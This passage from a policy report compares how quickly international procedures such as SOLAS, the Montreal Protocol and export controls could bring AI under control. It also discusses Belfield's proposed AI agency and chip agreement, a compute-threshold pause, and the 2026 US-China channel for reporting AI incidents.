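These procedures look faster if they are timed from when governments adopt a change. Times in the table run from the proposal where possible, and include the six months' notice that SOLAS and the Montreal Protocol require. The growth figures use the 3.6-month doubling time.

| Procedure | Proposal to effect | Growth in time horizon | Adds new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
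| SOLAS tacit acceptance | 24 to 30 months | 100 to 320 times | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, changed limit | 14 to 16 months | 15 to 22 times | No |
| Montreal Protocol, new substance | 25 to 33 months | 120 to 570 times | Yes |
| Drug scheduling, fentanyl chemicals | 12 months | 10 times | Yes, within an agreed test |
| US 0Y521 series | Days after the decision | Almost none | Yes, temporarily |

None of the international procedures in the table put a new item under control in less than a year. Drafters relying on the fastest would still need to leave room for tenfold growth or cover the gap with an interim control. The last row excludes the time American officials spent deciding what to list, which can be long.

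### Export controls inside an AI treaty

Some researchers would make export controls one part of a wider agreement on AI. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge gives the best-developed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify whether a country regulates frontier AI properly. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

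This would give governments a reason to accept controls, which Wassenaar does not. A country that imports its chips would gain access by joining and lose it by leaving, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between six and 59 for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. A chip agreement could therefore start with a few governments, although each would have a strong bargaining position.

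The incentive is weakest for the countries that matter most, because the United States would not need the agreement to get chips and China is building its own supply. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

Speed is another weakness. Belfield expects these institutions to take "years or decades" to build, as the nuclear ones did, and suggests starting with smaller steps. Governments would first give advanced chips unique identifiers and keep a registry of them, then track each chip from owner to owner and audit a random sample. These steps would help any chip control, including existing American ones, and a few producer states could take them without waiting for a treaty.

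Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "pause button" to prevent training runs above a compute threshold. It would combine export controls, production quotas, hardware limits, and checks on who buys and uses computing power. They argue that rules without verification encourage governments and companies to cheat in secret.

Verification could also make it easier for governments to give up their vetoes. A government that can check whether its rivals are complying takes less risk when it accepts a limit on its own companies. Wassenaar members cannot check this way, because they rely on each other's notifications and have no power to inspect. But verification would have to come before the faster voting rule, and much of the hardware for it does not yet exist. An agreement of this kind might eventually let members adopt new thresholds quickly, but it could not bring in the first AI category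 any sooner.

### The US-China talks on incidents

In September 2026, at talks in New York led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the United States and China proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, a much smaller first step than an export control. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations of AI theft. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials also discussed early warnings of potential threats.

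Within days, Presidents Trump and Xi had approved a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "Super Intelligence (SI) incidents", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. A control list would need matching terms so that exporters in both countries knew it covered the same item.

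The agreement was quick because it required so little. Neither country has to stop selling anything, and each decides what to report. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) described China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. The agreement also did not restrain either government's export policy. China published its draft AI controls three weeks later, and the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips a month after that.

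A working channel could still help with controls. If a model gave attackers a new capability, both governments could learn of it on the same day, and each could impose an interim control under its own law without a shared list. Each would need to trust the other to report promptly and not use the channel to learn about its rival's models.
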